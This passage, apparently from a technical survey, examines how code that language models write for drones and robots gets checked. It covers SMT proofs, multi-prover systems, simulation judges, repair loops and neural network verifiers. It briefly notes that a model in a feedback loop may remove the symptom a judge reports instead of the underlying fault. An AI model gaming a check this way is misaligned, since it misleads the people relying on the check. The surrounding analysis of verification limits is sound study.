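Contracts of this kind already work for generated Python. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes functions that decide whether a software agent may take an action, along with each function's preconditions and postconditions. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that each function satisfies its contract, and any failure goes back to the model.

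### From code to constraints

Quantities such as charge and altitude are awkward for a model checker because every value adds states. An SMT solver can treat them as unknown numbers. Suppose a language model writes this function, which chooses the next altitude for a climbing drone, in metres:

```python
def next_altitude(h, target):
    if target - h > 10:
        return h + 10
    return target
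```

The rule is that the result must never exceed 120. The proof takes four steps:

1. The translator replaces the inputs with unknowns and states their permitted ranges: 0 ≤ *h* ≤ 120 and 0 ≤ *target* ≤ 120.
2. It turns the code into an equation with two cases: *result* = *h* + 10 if *target* − *h* > 10, and *result* = *target* otherwise.
3. It adds the opposite of the rule: *result* > 120.
4. The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all of these constraints together.

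In the first case, *h* must be below 110, so the result is below 120. In the second, the result equals the target, which is at most 120. Neither case allows a result above 120, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Because the query in step 3 was for a violation, this answer means that no inputs in the permitted ranges cause one.

The proof covers only inputs within the assumed ranges. If the target could go up to 150, the solver would find a violation, such as *h* = 115 and *target* = 130, which gives 125. An operator who relies on the original proof has to make sure that no target above 120 reaches the function.

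### Three safety properties for 174 controllers

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues applied this method to a large collection of generated programs in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026). The programs control a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in several passes. Before each pass, a program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model, nearly always Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote and revised the programs in Python, using results from simulated runs.

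The researchers ran an automatic audit on 174 programs, taking a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The audit begins with 29 checks on the structure of the code, including checks for forbidden imports and unguarded divisions. An *interval analysis* then calculates the range of each result. For example, if the slab is 5 to 110 millimetres thick and the target is 5 to 15, the thickness still to remove is between −10 and 105. This method is fast, but it is crude because it treats the two values as unrelated and so includes cases where the slab is already thinner than its target. For 55 per cent of the programs, it could not confirm that the chosen reduction was within bounds.

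The audit also has 11 formal requirements. The solver, Z3, tries to prove some of them, and the audit tests whatever the solver cannot settle on 207 inputs, 200 of them random and seven chosen as difficult cases. The results for the six requirements that Z3 could in principle handle were:

| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample | Left to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never roll below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 |
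| Never exceed the limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Never choose a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 |
| Smaller grain in the steel, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 |
| Higher force, lower rolling speed | 45 | 2 | 127 |

The first three rows, which are the safety properties, have a perfect score because every program receives a *mask* at each pass, a list of the reductions currently allowed. If the slab has thickness *h* and target *t*, and the mill's limit is *L*, a reduction *r* is on the list only if *r* ≤ min(*L*, 0.7*h*, *h* − *t*). Because *r* is at most *h* − *t*, no reduction on the list can take the slab below its target. Z3 proves that every choice within the mask is safe, but the audit only tests whether a particular program stays within the mask.

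The simulator also forces every choice into the mask before the mill acts on it. Safety therefore comes more from the mask than from the 174 programs, much as PEACE relies on a small layer that enforces altitude limits. This is a good design because one simple proof covers any program the language model might write. But the proof does not mean that Z3 followed the logic of 174 different controllers and found them all safe.

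Siboni and colleagues describe their proofs as proofs of *partial correctness*, which usually means that if a program finishes, its result satisfies the specification. *Total correctness* also requires that the program finish.

Their proofs are also partial because they cover only the arithmetic and branches that the translator can handle. Only the random tests cover crashes, list access and output bounds. This matters because 45 per cent of the programs contain a division with no protection against a zero divisor. If such a division failed, the program would return no result, and a proof about its results would not cover what the mill does next.

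The tests also miss some faults. They found 13 programs in which a thicker slab could lead to a smaller reduction, but they missed the same fault in the highest-scoring program. With a target of 5 millimetres, that program removes 2.0 millimetres from a 7.00-millimetre slab but only 0.7 from a 7.05-millimetre slab. Random inputs are unlikely to fall on such a narrow boundary. A solver could easily find the fault if the translator could handle the code.

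### FORGE and its three provers

Different provers detect different faults, so Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check each program with three. In their system, FORGE, Claude Opus 4.8 writes a robot controller in Java, a common general-purpose programming language. The system then extracts formal models from the code and passes them to the provers:

- *Dafny* checks each change of mode, for example from "moving" to "turning", against a contract.
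- *FDR4* searches the behaviour of the whole controller for *deadlocks*, in which it can no longer respond to any event, and for endless internal loops.
- *Isabelle*, a theorem prover, checks invariants and looks for modes that no operation covers.

When a proof fails, FORGE translates the failure into an instruction about specific lines of Java, and Claude revises them. The developers do not have to read the formal models.

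Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on a small ground robot with 23 requirements, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle with 51, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks with 81. They ran each case five times, and all 15 runs passed every check after two or three rounds. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long. Excluding the time Claude took to write the code, each run took about 2 to 15 minutes.

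In a comparison, Claude wrote 30 programs in a single attempt without feedback, and none passed. This result overstates how serious the errors were. All ten programs for the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot used a name that collided with a reserved word, which prevents a proof but doesn't necessarily make the robot misbehave.

In a second, more informative comparison, Claude still saw errors from compiling the code and extracting the models, but not the provers' results. All 15 final programs failed at least one prover. Six failed only Dafny and two failed only Isabelle, so dropping either prover would have allowed some of these programs to pass.

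A prover can reject a controller even when the robot would do nothing wrong. In its final mode, the chemical detector does nothing more. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this mode, but Isabelle rejected it because no operation covered it. Wei and colleagues call the original behaviour harmless, and the correction was to add an operation that keeps the controller idle.

A successful proof can also establish little about the script. In an early version of FORGE, some of the generated proof tasks only required the provers to show that "true" is true. Wei and colleagues replaced these tasks and added an automatic check for empty ones.

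The contracts call for the same caution because FORGE derives them from the Java code. If Claude wrote the wrong safety distance, the contract would probably contain the same error. Another check confirms that some part of the code implements each requirement, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish whether the implementation is correct. A verified FORGE controller is therefore consistent and free of certain kinds of deadlock, which is useful but far from a proof that the underwater vehicle avoids collisions.

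The method also suits a permanent controller better than a script for one flight. Someone must first write detailed requirements, and a developer is supposed to review the code at each of five stages, which is more work than a farmer will do to get three photographs.

### A specification from the script's own author

A language model can supply the requirements as well, but the proof then loses much of its value. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system for robot arms, NeSyRo. GPT-4o-mini writes both a task specification and a Python program from one instruction, and Z3 checks whether they agree. If they don't, the model tries again and may rewrite the specification along with the program. A conflict could therefore disappear because the specification became weaker, and the paper does not report how often this happened.

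NeSyRo then checks the program one action at a time. A planner outputs 1 if the conditions for the action hold and 0 if they don't, and another language model estimates how plausible the action is. If the product of the two numbers is too low, the robot first gathers information, for example by testing whether a drawer is locked, and the model revises the program.

The simulated experiments show how much each part contributed. They covered four types of task, each with four levels of missing information. Averaged over all 16 combinations, the success rates were:

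| Method | All conditions | Most information missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 36% | 18% | 73% |
| Code as Policies with the Z3 check | 39% | 23% | 79% |
| Full NeSyRo | 69% | 61% | 86% |

The Z3 check alone added three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from letting the robot look before it acted. Like AeroGen's results, this suggests that missing facts cause more failures than faulty logic. A proof cannot help with missing facts when the same model guessed them for both the program and the specification.

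On a real robot arm with incomplete information, the full NeSyRo system succeeded in 58 per cent of trials and Code as Policies in 11 per cent. The number of irreversible actions, which can permanently ruin a task, fell from 53 to 7. Ahn and colleagues did not test the Z3 check separately on the real arm, so these figures are evidence for the whole system but do not show how much the proof contributed.

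### What a proof leaves out

**The specification may be wrong.** One of the rules that Yang and colleagues used for training appears to contain an error. It is printed as G(¬(*pedestrian* ∨ *car* ∨ ¬*stop sign*) → X ¬*stop*), where ∨ means "or". Under this rule, a robot that sees a stop sign but no pedestrian or car must not stop in the next step. The researchers presumably meant to forbid stopping for no reason, which would require removing the ¬ before *stop sign*. This may be only a misprint, but a model checker would check controllers against the formula as written.

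The requirements can also omit a necessary rule. The best steel-rolling program satisfied all three safety properties but failed to finish in 5 of 42 unfamiliar scenarios. In one of them, the slab was 0.000015 millimetres too thick for the program to select its final pass. The program set a reduction of 0.5 millimetres instead, but the mill did not act on reductions below 1 millimetre, so this repeated at every pass until the run ended. The 11 requirements did not include a rule that the program must make progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line rule that would have exposed the fault.

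**The model may leave out the physics.** The same program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 simulated scenarios, compared with 4 times for the researchers' simple handwritten program. The proofs did not cover these violations because they concern the reduction the program chooses, not the resulting force. Yang and colleagues' model has no positions, speeds or battery. A proof about braking distance would need a model that combines a controller's decisions with continuous motion, which FORGE does not support.

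**The translation may change the program's meaning.** An early version of Siboni and colleagues' translator kept a variable's old value when it couldn't handle an assignment. As a result, the reduction was always zero in the translation of the best program. Z3 then "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab never leads to a smaller reduction, although this is false for the best program, which was one of the 63. After the correction, Z3 could not prove it for any of the 174 programs.

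Another error made Z3 compare a fixed formula with itself, so it reported that all 174 programs satisfied the requirement on waiting times, when the correct number of proofs was 98. In both cases the solver worked correctly but was given the wrong constraints. The researchers found and corrected these errors before publishing the final results, but a smaller audit might have missed them. Wei and colleagues also state that they have not shown that FORGE's models have the same meaning as the Java code.

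Some language features have no translation. Siboni and colleagues' translator cannot follow helper functions or most operations on lists of numbers. It now marks the affected values as unknown and leaves the requirement to the tests, which avoids a false proof but leaves the requirement unproven. FORGE instead rejects any program that contains such features, which keeps the proof but limits how the model may write. Either approach is safer than skipping a line that can't be translated, which is how the false proofs arose.

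**Models often leave out timing.** In the gate example, the corrected script lands the drone in the step after it checks for people, but the automaton doesn't specify how long a step takes. If the drone's computer is busy and the landing command starts three seconds late, a person has time to walk underneath, even though the steps run in the order the proof requires. FORGE's models for FDR4 include time, but in whole ticks, and somebody has to make sure the real computer keeps pace with them.

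**The proof does not cover the command library.** The automaton treats `land` as one indivisible step and assumes the answer from `person_below` is correct. If the camera misses a child in a dark coat, the script correctly follows the "clear" branch and the drone lands on her. VeriGuard has a similar weakness in software, because a language model fills in the inputs to the verified function while the agent runs. Miculicich and colleagues can prove that the function makes the right decision for the inputs it receives, but not that those inputs describe the real situation.

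## Testing scripts in simulation and repairing them

A simulator runs the script together with the command library and a model of the machine's motion and sensors, so it can expose faults that a proof about the script does not cover. However, each run tests only one case.

### From a scene to a verdict

A simulation check, here of the farmer's repaired script, has four steps:

1. **Fix the scene.** Someone sets the positions of the gate, the drone's home and any obstacles, along with the wind and the starting charge.
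2. **Run the script.** The simulator carries out each command and calculates the motion in small time steps.
3. **Record the trace.** The simulator logs position, heading and charge, plus events such as photographs and collisions.
4. **Judge the trace.** A person or a program compares it with what should have happened.

With a full battery, the drone ends the trace on the ground beside the gate. The check finds this fault only if the judge is told that the drone should end at home.

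The simulated scene can also be wrong, especially if a language model builds it. *AURORA* (2026) describes a system that turns written requests into joint simulations of road traffic and drones. The system measures each requirement during the run, because a generated scenario can run without errors and still not match the request.

There are three common kinds of judge. A *reference path* works for tasks with one right answer. For simple navigation, Astu and colleagues fail any flight whose number of waypoints differs from the reference, so a drone that made a harmless extra stop would fail. A *formal rule*, such as "photograph the gate and later land at home", accepts every path that satisfies it, but it doesn't check anything its author left out. A *language model* can judge requests that nobody has turned into a rule, but it makes mistakes. AeroEval's judge accepted 3 of 12 bad flights.

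### Describing the flight in words

A language model judges a flight better when it receives a description instead of raw coordinates. CLG, the drone system that Astu and colleagues used for comparison, relies on this. *Large Language Model-Driven Closed-Loop UAV Operation with Semantic Observations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CLG, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini in two separate roles, writing the code and judging the flight.

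After each simulated action, an ordinary program subtracts the drone's old position and heading from the new ones and writes the difference as a sentence. For example, a change from [0, 0, −11.5] to [0, 5, −11.5] is described as a flight of 5 metres east while facing north. The third number measures depth, so −11.5 is above the ground. The judge compares these sentences with the request and either approves the flight or lists the mismatches for the code writer. In one example, the drone had to fly a square, climb, and fly the square in reverse. The judge found that action 12 went west instead of east, and the next version of the code corrected it.

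Wang and colleagues tested 44 basic tasks of one or two actions and 20 advanced tasks of 6 to 19 actions, such as flying a figure of eight with the drone always facing forwards. They ran each task three times. A flight succeeded if every action matched the reference to within 1 metre and 4 degrees. CLG completed all the basic tasks. The results for the advanced tasks were:

| Method | Success rate |
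|---|---|
| No feedback | 67% |
| Code writer judges its own flights | 50% |
| Separate judge, raw numbers | 73% |
| Separate judge, description in words | 85% |

When the model that wrote the code also reviewed it, its feedback did more harm than good. A feedback loop can damage correct code if the reviewer reports faults that aren't there. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model amplifies its own errors when it reviews its own work.

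In a separate test, CLG's judge approved 98 per cent of correct flights and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. CLG's nine failures in 60 runs all came from four tasks, and it apparently failed two of those tasks every time.

The 85 per cent figure may not hold on other tests. Astu and colleagues ran CLG on 20 tasks from the same research, also with o3-mini, and it completed only 11. The reason for the drop is unclear. The tasks are flight patterns with no obstacles, so both figures measure correctness rather than safety.

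### Predicting the flight from the code alone

Building a simulated copy of an unusual robot takes expertise, and a task such as watching an area for 15 minutes can take a long time to simulate. *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation* (Wang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the simulator with a language model during repair. The model reads the code and describes the flight it would produce. A second model judges this description, as in CLG.

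The researchers used the same 20 advanced tasks and flew the final programs in two conventional simulators, AirSim and Gazebo, to measure success:

| Source of feedback | AirSim, o3-mini | AirSim, o4-mini | Gazebo, o3-mini | Gazebo, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the code directly | 43% | 33% | 55% | 25% |
| Simulator, raw numbers | 73% | 82% | 83% | 87% |
| Simulator, description in words | 85% | 88% | 88% | 93% |
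| Model predicts the flight in words | 85% | 90% | 87% | 93% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, so the last two rows are practically equal. Asking a model to describe the flight and then judge it worked far better than asking it to judge the code.

Wang and colleagues report that 97.5 to 100 per cent of the predictions were accurate, but they measured this only on correct programs. They prompted the model to infer the *intention* of the code, and a model that described what a program was probably meant to do would score just as well on correct programs but miss the errors in faulty ones. Judges given the predictions still recognised 90 to 92 per cent of incorrect programs, compared with 92 to 93 per cent for judges given simulator traces, which is some indirect evidence that this rarely happened.

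One worked example in the printed prompt contains a mistake. Under the prompt's coordinate rules, the example's code sends the drone east and later west, but the sample answer gives west and then east. If the model received the same text, it learned from an example with two of its four directions reversed.

The researchers also tried eight tasks on a real quadcopter and eight on a small ground vehicle, and 87.5 to 92 per cent succeeded. Text-based prediction can therefore find mistakes in the geometry of a flight using few resources. But it doesn't model physics, so it is a poor way to check whether the battery will last or the drone can stop before a wall.

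### Tests written in advance

Software engineers often write automatic tests before they write a program. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) applies this practice to a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal among fixed obstacles. The language model writes the whole controller, down to the wheel speeds, rather than a short script of commands.

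Some tests check the script's text, for example for forbidden libraries. Others check single components, such as whether the route planner's path avoids every obstacle. The rest run the complete controller. On a flat map, the robot must cut its distance to the goal by 30 per cent within 400 steps and get to within 20 pixels of the goal by step 2,500, without a collision.

If any test fails, GPT-4o edits the code. If one edit isn't enough, GPT-4o adds a rule to the prompt and the original model writes a new controller. Tripathi and colleagues ran each model five times, with up to 20 rounds per run:

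| Model that writes the controller | Candidates that passed | Runs that passed at the first attempt | Rounds until all five runs had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 0 of 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 2 of 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 2 of 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 3 of 5 | 5 |

In Webots, a three-dimensional physics simulator, all five runs of every model, even the weakest, passed within two to nine rounds.

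However, these are the same tests that supplied the feedback, on the same fixed map. A controller can pass because it suits this map, and Tripathi and colleagues don't test the finished controllers on another one. In the Webots prompt, they also tell the model to use the robot's true position, which the simulator supplies. A real robot has to estimate its position from its sensors, so a controller that passes isn't necessarily ready to use, although they call it deployable.

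One published run shows that a repair can make a controller worse. GPT-5.2's first controller came within 102.5 pixels of the goal. After the first edit, the robot started 222.4 pixels away and got no closer than 199.9. New rules in the prompt and one more edit then produced a controller that passed.

### What a series of successful runs establishes

Even a perfect judge can only assess the scenes that somebody simulates. Suppose a script fails in a share *f* of all the scenes it might meet, and someone tests it in *n* scenes picked at random from these. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on *f*, set this chance to 5 per cent:

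(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 per cent. A script that fails in 1 per cent of scenes has about a one in 20 chance of passing all 300 runs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 runs without a failure.

With very few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, and AeroEval's three successful flights with a real drone are compatible with a rate of up to 63 per cent.

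The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and represent real operation. A simulator without random variation produces the same trace every time it runs the same script in the same scene, so 300 such runs count as one. CLG's 60 runs covered only 20 tasks, and its failures clustered in four of them, so the runs also provide less information than runs of 60 different tasks would.

The scenes must also include the conditions the machine will meet, in roughly the right proportions. If the simulator has no gusts of wind, 3,000 runs don't test how the script handles gusts. The same limitation applies to far more detailed simulators, including the digital twin of Perseverance.

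Repairing a script also invalidates the count. Suppose a script fails in scene 212, the model rewrites it, and the new version passes all 300 scenes. The rewrite was a response to scene 212, so those scenes are no longer a random sample for the new version, which needs to be tested on 300 fresh ones.

Finally, the bound applies only to what the runs sampled. Running one delivery script in 300 scenes supports a claim about that script. Each order gets a new script, so a claim about the model that writes them requires a sample of scripts from many orders.

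### Searching every placement at once

Random tests easily miss rare arrangements. If a crane could stand in any of 10,000 places and 20 of them would cause a collision, 300 random tests would miss all 20 more than half the time. An SMT solver can search all the places at once.

In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues do this for a simulated drone mission. They divide the space into a three-dimensional grid and represent the surroundings with unknown whole numbers for the corners and height of each obstacle, the corners of each forbidden zone, and the altitude limit. They set bounds on each number. For example, an obstacle might be two to four cells wide, with its western edge between columns 40 and 70. The start and destination must stay clear.

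The drone follows fixed rules. It flies towards the destination one cell at a time, climbs if an obstacle is in its way, and steps sideways to avoid a forbidden zone. Its state *X* at each step consists of its mode (such as taking off, flying or landed), its position and its charge. Every move uses the same amount of charge. The mission requirement Φ is that the drone lands at the destination within *K* steps, avoids all obstacles and forbidden zones, and never exceeds the altitude limit or runs out of charge.

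If θ stands for all the unknown numbers that describe the surroundings, the solver receives this query:

∃θ ∃*X*₀, …, *X*_K : Run(*X*, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(*X*, θ)

The solver checks whether the requirement can fail in any allowed surroundings during a flight that follows the rules. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no placement within the bounds can cause a failure within *K* steps.

For a single obstacle and a single zone, the published bounds for surroundings away from the route allow about 224 million placements. Simulating them at one per second would take seven years. The solver, Z3, needed seconds per query, even with up to four obstacles and four zones:

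| Grid (cells per side) | Bounds away from the route | Longest query | Bounds near the route | Longest query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | no violation in 7,908 queries | 7.4 s | violation in all 4,861 | 2.2 s |
| 100 | no violation in 3,643 | 9.6 s | violation in all 3,526 | 2.3 s |
| 125 | no violation in 2,285 | 16.4 s | violation in all 2,379 | 3.0 s |

In one query that found a violation, the solver took 0.41 seconds to place a forbidden zone across the first part of the route. This shows that a dangerous placement exists, and random tests can estimate how likely one is.

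The number of queries without a violation is less impressive than it looks. In the example that Ul Ain and colleagues explain, every obstacle and zone starts at row 38 or beyond and the drone never goes past row 28, so it is clear without a solver that the drone cannot reach them. A harder and more useful test would put obstacles close enough to make the drone swerve, in places where its rules still allow it to avoid them.

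On the smallest grid, which is only 25 cells wide, the solver reported no violation in 39,050 queries. But the published bounds place every obstacle at column 40 or beyond, outside that grid. If those bounds applied, no allowed surroundings existed, and the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable" for any drone, even an unsafe one. Checking first that the solver can find one example of allowed surroundings would reveal this problem.

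The model also simplifies the flight by checking safety only at the grid positions where a step ends, so a drone could clip an obstacle's corner between two of them. The example lists positions in rows 4, 16 and 28, although the drone is supposed to move one cell at a time. If the model checked only those positions in that stretch, it would miss an obstacle four cells wide between two of them.

Obstacles in the model never move, and the model leaves out the drone's speed, braking distance and exposure to wind. Ul Ain and colleagues simplified it this way so that they could check a mission before anyone chooses a drone. They also wrote the rules for the drone by hand. To check a generated script this way, someone would first have to translate it into the solver's language, which could introduce errors.

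### How a repair loop lets bad scripts through

A repair loop uses the judge again and again, so the judge's mistakes accumulate. Suppose a share *p* of the candidate scripts is good. The judge accepts every good script and, by mistake, a share *a* of the bad ones. Among the accepted scripts, the bad share is then

(1 − *p*)*a* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If 20 of 100 candidate scripts are good (*p* = 0.2) and the judge accepts all of them plus a quarter of the 80 bad ones (*a* = 0.25), half of the 40 accepted scripts are bad. A stricter judge (*a* = 0.05) accepts the same 20 good scripts but only 4 bad ones, so the bad share falls to 4 in 24, or 17 per cent.

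Now let the model try again whenever the judge rejects a script, and assume that *p* and *a* stay the same:

| Attempts allowed | Runs that pass, *a* = 0.25 | Runs that pass with a bad script | Runs that pass, *a* = 0.05 | Runs that pass with a bad script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 24% | 4% |
| 4 | 87% | 44% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 94% | 16% |

More attempts raise the pass rate because each one is another chance of acceptance. They don't make the judge more accurate, so the share of accepted scripts that are bad stays at one half or one sixth. The lenient judge also produces the higher pass rate, so a developer who compares systems by pass rate alone could easily choose the worse one.

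AeroEval fits this pattern, since it accepted only about 16 per cent of its candidates but 88 per cent of its runs succeeded. Its judge accepted 48 of the 151 candidates that reached the simulator. If the judge accepts a quarter of bad flights, the formula implies that roughly 70 per cent of those 48 were bad. If it accepts only 9 per cent of bad flights, the lowest rate that its small test makes plausible, about 21 per cent of the 48 would be bad.

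The higher estimate is probably too pessimistic. In the tower inspection, the judge accepted only 6 of 70 simulated candidates, which would be very unlikely if it accepted a quarter of the bad ones. The false acceptance rate evidently varies with the mission, so Astu and colleagues would need expert labels for each type of mission to measure it.

In practice, *p* also differs between tasks. Suppose the model writes a good script 40 per cent of the time for half of the tasks and never for the other half. The average is still 20 per cent, and with *a* = 0.25 half of the scripts accepted at the first attempt are bad. With unlimited attempts, 64 per cent of the accepted scripts are bad, because the tasks the model can't do stay in the loop until the judge wrongly accepts a script.

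CLG's judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad scripts, so it has a 47 per cent chance of accepting at least one of six bad scripts and a 65 per cent chance with ten. When the model cannot do a task, a longer loop mostly increases the chance that the judge will accept a bad script.

Feedback can change *p* during the loop, often for the better. CLG's success rate rose over the first few rounds, peaked at six, and then fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's tendency to respond to complaints by changing code, even when the code no longer needs it. How much feedback helps also depends on the model. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), a benchmark that runs generated device software in simulation, found that models differ in how well they check their own work and how much they rely on feedback from hidden tests.

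Feedback may also raise *a*. If the judge repeatedly reports one symptom, the model may learn to remove the symptom instead of the fault. It therefore makes sense to keep a second judge, or a set of unused scenes, for a single final check whose results never go back to the model. Suppose half of the accepted scripts are bad, and the final check passes all the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The share of bad scripts then falls from 50 to about 5 per cent, provided the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

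### The 4/δ result

A developer also needs to know how long a loop between a language model and a formal verifier will take. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro et al., 2025) offers a formula for this. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding invariants for its loops, and proving it with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model repeats the stage if it fails.

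A stage with success probability δ takes 1/δ attempts on average, so four stages take 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5. If δ is above zero, the loop ends with probability 1. Both conclusions follow from the assumptions.

Dantas and colleagues support the formula with 90,000 trials, all of which reached the verified state. The trials used no language model or verifier. Each one added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, and all 90,000 ran in a tenth of a second of computing time. The close match between the formula and the trials shows that the arithmetic is right, but it is no evidence that real loops behave this way. The paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

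The main doubt is whether δ stays constant. The paper quotes success rates of 0.36 to 0.88 from other research as typical values, but these are averages over many problems. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model solves each problem half the time, or that it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case half of the loops never end. AeroEval's results are closer to the second case than the theorem allows. It accepted 10 of 11 candidates for the cable inspection, while 4 of its 10 tower inspections failed to produce an accepted program within 15 attempts.

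The paper also calls 4/δ a worst-case ceiling, although it is an average. With δ = 0.5, 4/δ is eight, but about 36 per cent of loops take more than eight attempts, and in the paper's simulation one in a hundred took more than 17.

The theorem also gives a formula for setting time limits, but it is wrong. It bounds the probability of needing more than *k* attempts by α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant that depends on δ. With δ = 0.5, α is at most 8 under the usual definitions, so the formula gives at most a 3 per cent chance of needing more than eight attempts. The true chance in the same model is the 36 per cent above. The formula uses the rate for a single stage, but the loop has to complete four. A developer who set a time limit from it would cut off far more loops than expected.

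Even a correct time limit would not show that the accepted script is good, because the loop ends when the verifier accepts a script, and the verifier checks scripts against whatever specification it has. With an unreliable judge, the chance of acceptance per attempt is *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*, where the second term is the chance of producing and accepting a bad script. With *p* = 0.2, replacing the strict judge (*a* = 0.05) with the lenient one (*a* = 0.25) cuts the average from 4.2 attempts to 2.5 because the lenient judge accepts more bad scripts.

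## Verifying planners that are learned or that decide live

Every check described so far starts from a script that somebody can read before the machine moves, but some machines have no script. A *learned planner* is a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. Other robots ask a language model for the next move at every step, as WayFinder does when obstacles trap its robot. Both kinds of planner consist of thousands or billions of numbers set by training, and none of those numbers stands for a rule such as "stay out of the yard". A checker therefore has to treat the planner as a mathematical function and prove something about its outputs. Researchers have become good at this for small networks, but nobody can yet do it for a large language model.

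### Bounding what a network can output

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of *neurons*. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. In the most common design, it then applies *ReLU*, which replaces a negative result with zero. A verifier takes a range for each input and a rule about the outputs, and tries to prove that the outputs follow the rule for all inputs within those ranges.

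Suppose a toy network reads the distance *x* to an obstacle, between 0 and 2 metres, and outputs a speed, which must not exceed 3 metres per second. It has two neurons, *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(2 − *x*), and the speed is *a* + *b*. The simplest verification method calculates a range for each neuron separately and adds the ranges. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 2, so the method gives a range of 0 to 4 for the speed and cannot confirm that it stays within the limit. The speed is always 2, because *b* falls by the same amount that *a* rises, but the separate ranges don't include that relationship.

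Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *a* is between 0 and 1 and *b* is between 1 and 2, so the speed is at most 3. The other half gives the same bound, and together the two results prove that the speed never exceeds 3. A verifier can also track formulas instead of ranges. Here *a* = *x* and *b* = 2 − *x*, which add up to 2, so the range doesn't need to be split.

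The best verifiers combine these ideas. They carry linear bounds through the network and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, a procedure called *branch and bound*. A split often creates two cases, one where a neuron's sum is positive and one where it is negative. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier succeeds only if its bounds make most of these splits unnecessary.

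### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its research version uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, from "no turn needed" to a strong left or right turn. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score. One rule is that "no turn needed" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

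In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten such rules together with Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks. Four of the rules apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, making 186 questions. The original attempts took seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed, but the competition does not separate their effects.

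A proof here covers one piece of advice at one moment. It does not show that two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on a series of such decisions and on how the aircraft fly.

### Network sizes in 2025 and 2026

The competition is the best public record of what verifiers can attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. Eleven teams entered in 2026, with 13 tools. A selection from the 2026 problems gives an idea of the range:

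| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | steers a simulated quadrotor | 275 | the flight settles at its target |
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft to turn | 13,000 | advice suits the situation |
| ViT | recognises small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | same answer after tiny changes in every pixel |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | output stays close to a simple formula |
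| TinyImageNet | recognises pictures | 3.6 million | same answer after tiny changes |
| VGGNet16 | recognises photographs | 138 million | same answer after tiny changes |

The tools do not necessarily solve every problem in the sets listed in this table. Size is also only part of the difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so the verifier has a very small region to examine. Another set tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a hovering drone can easily sway about a centimetre.

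Networks for verification also need special training, which has drawbacks. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that labels 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier can confirm for only 66 per cent that the label is correct and stays correct under tiny changes to the picture. A wider version labels 85 per cent correctly, but the confirmed share falls to 60 per cent. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, left 5 per cent of 60,000 questions across six networks undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

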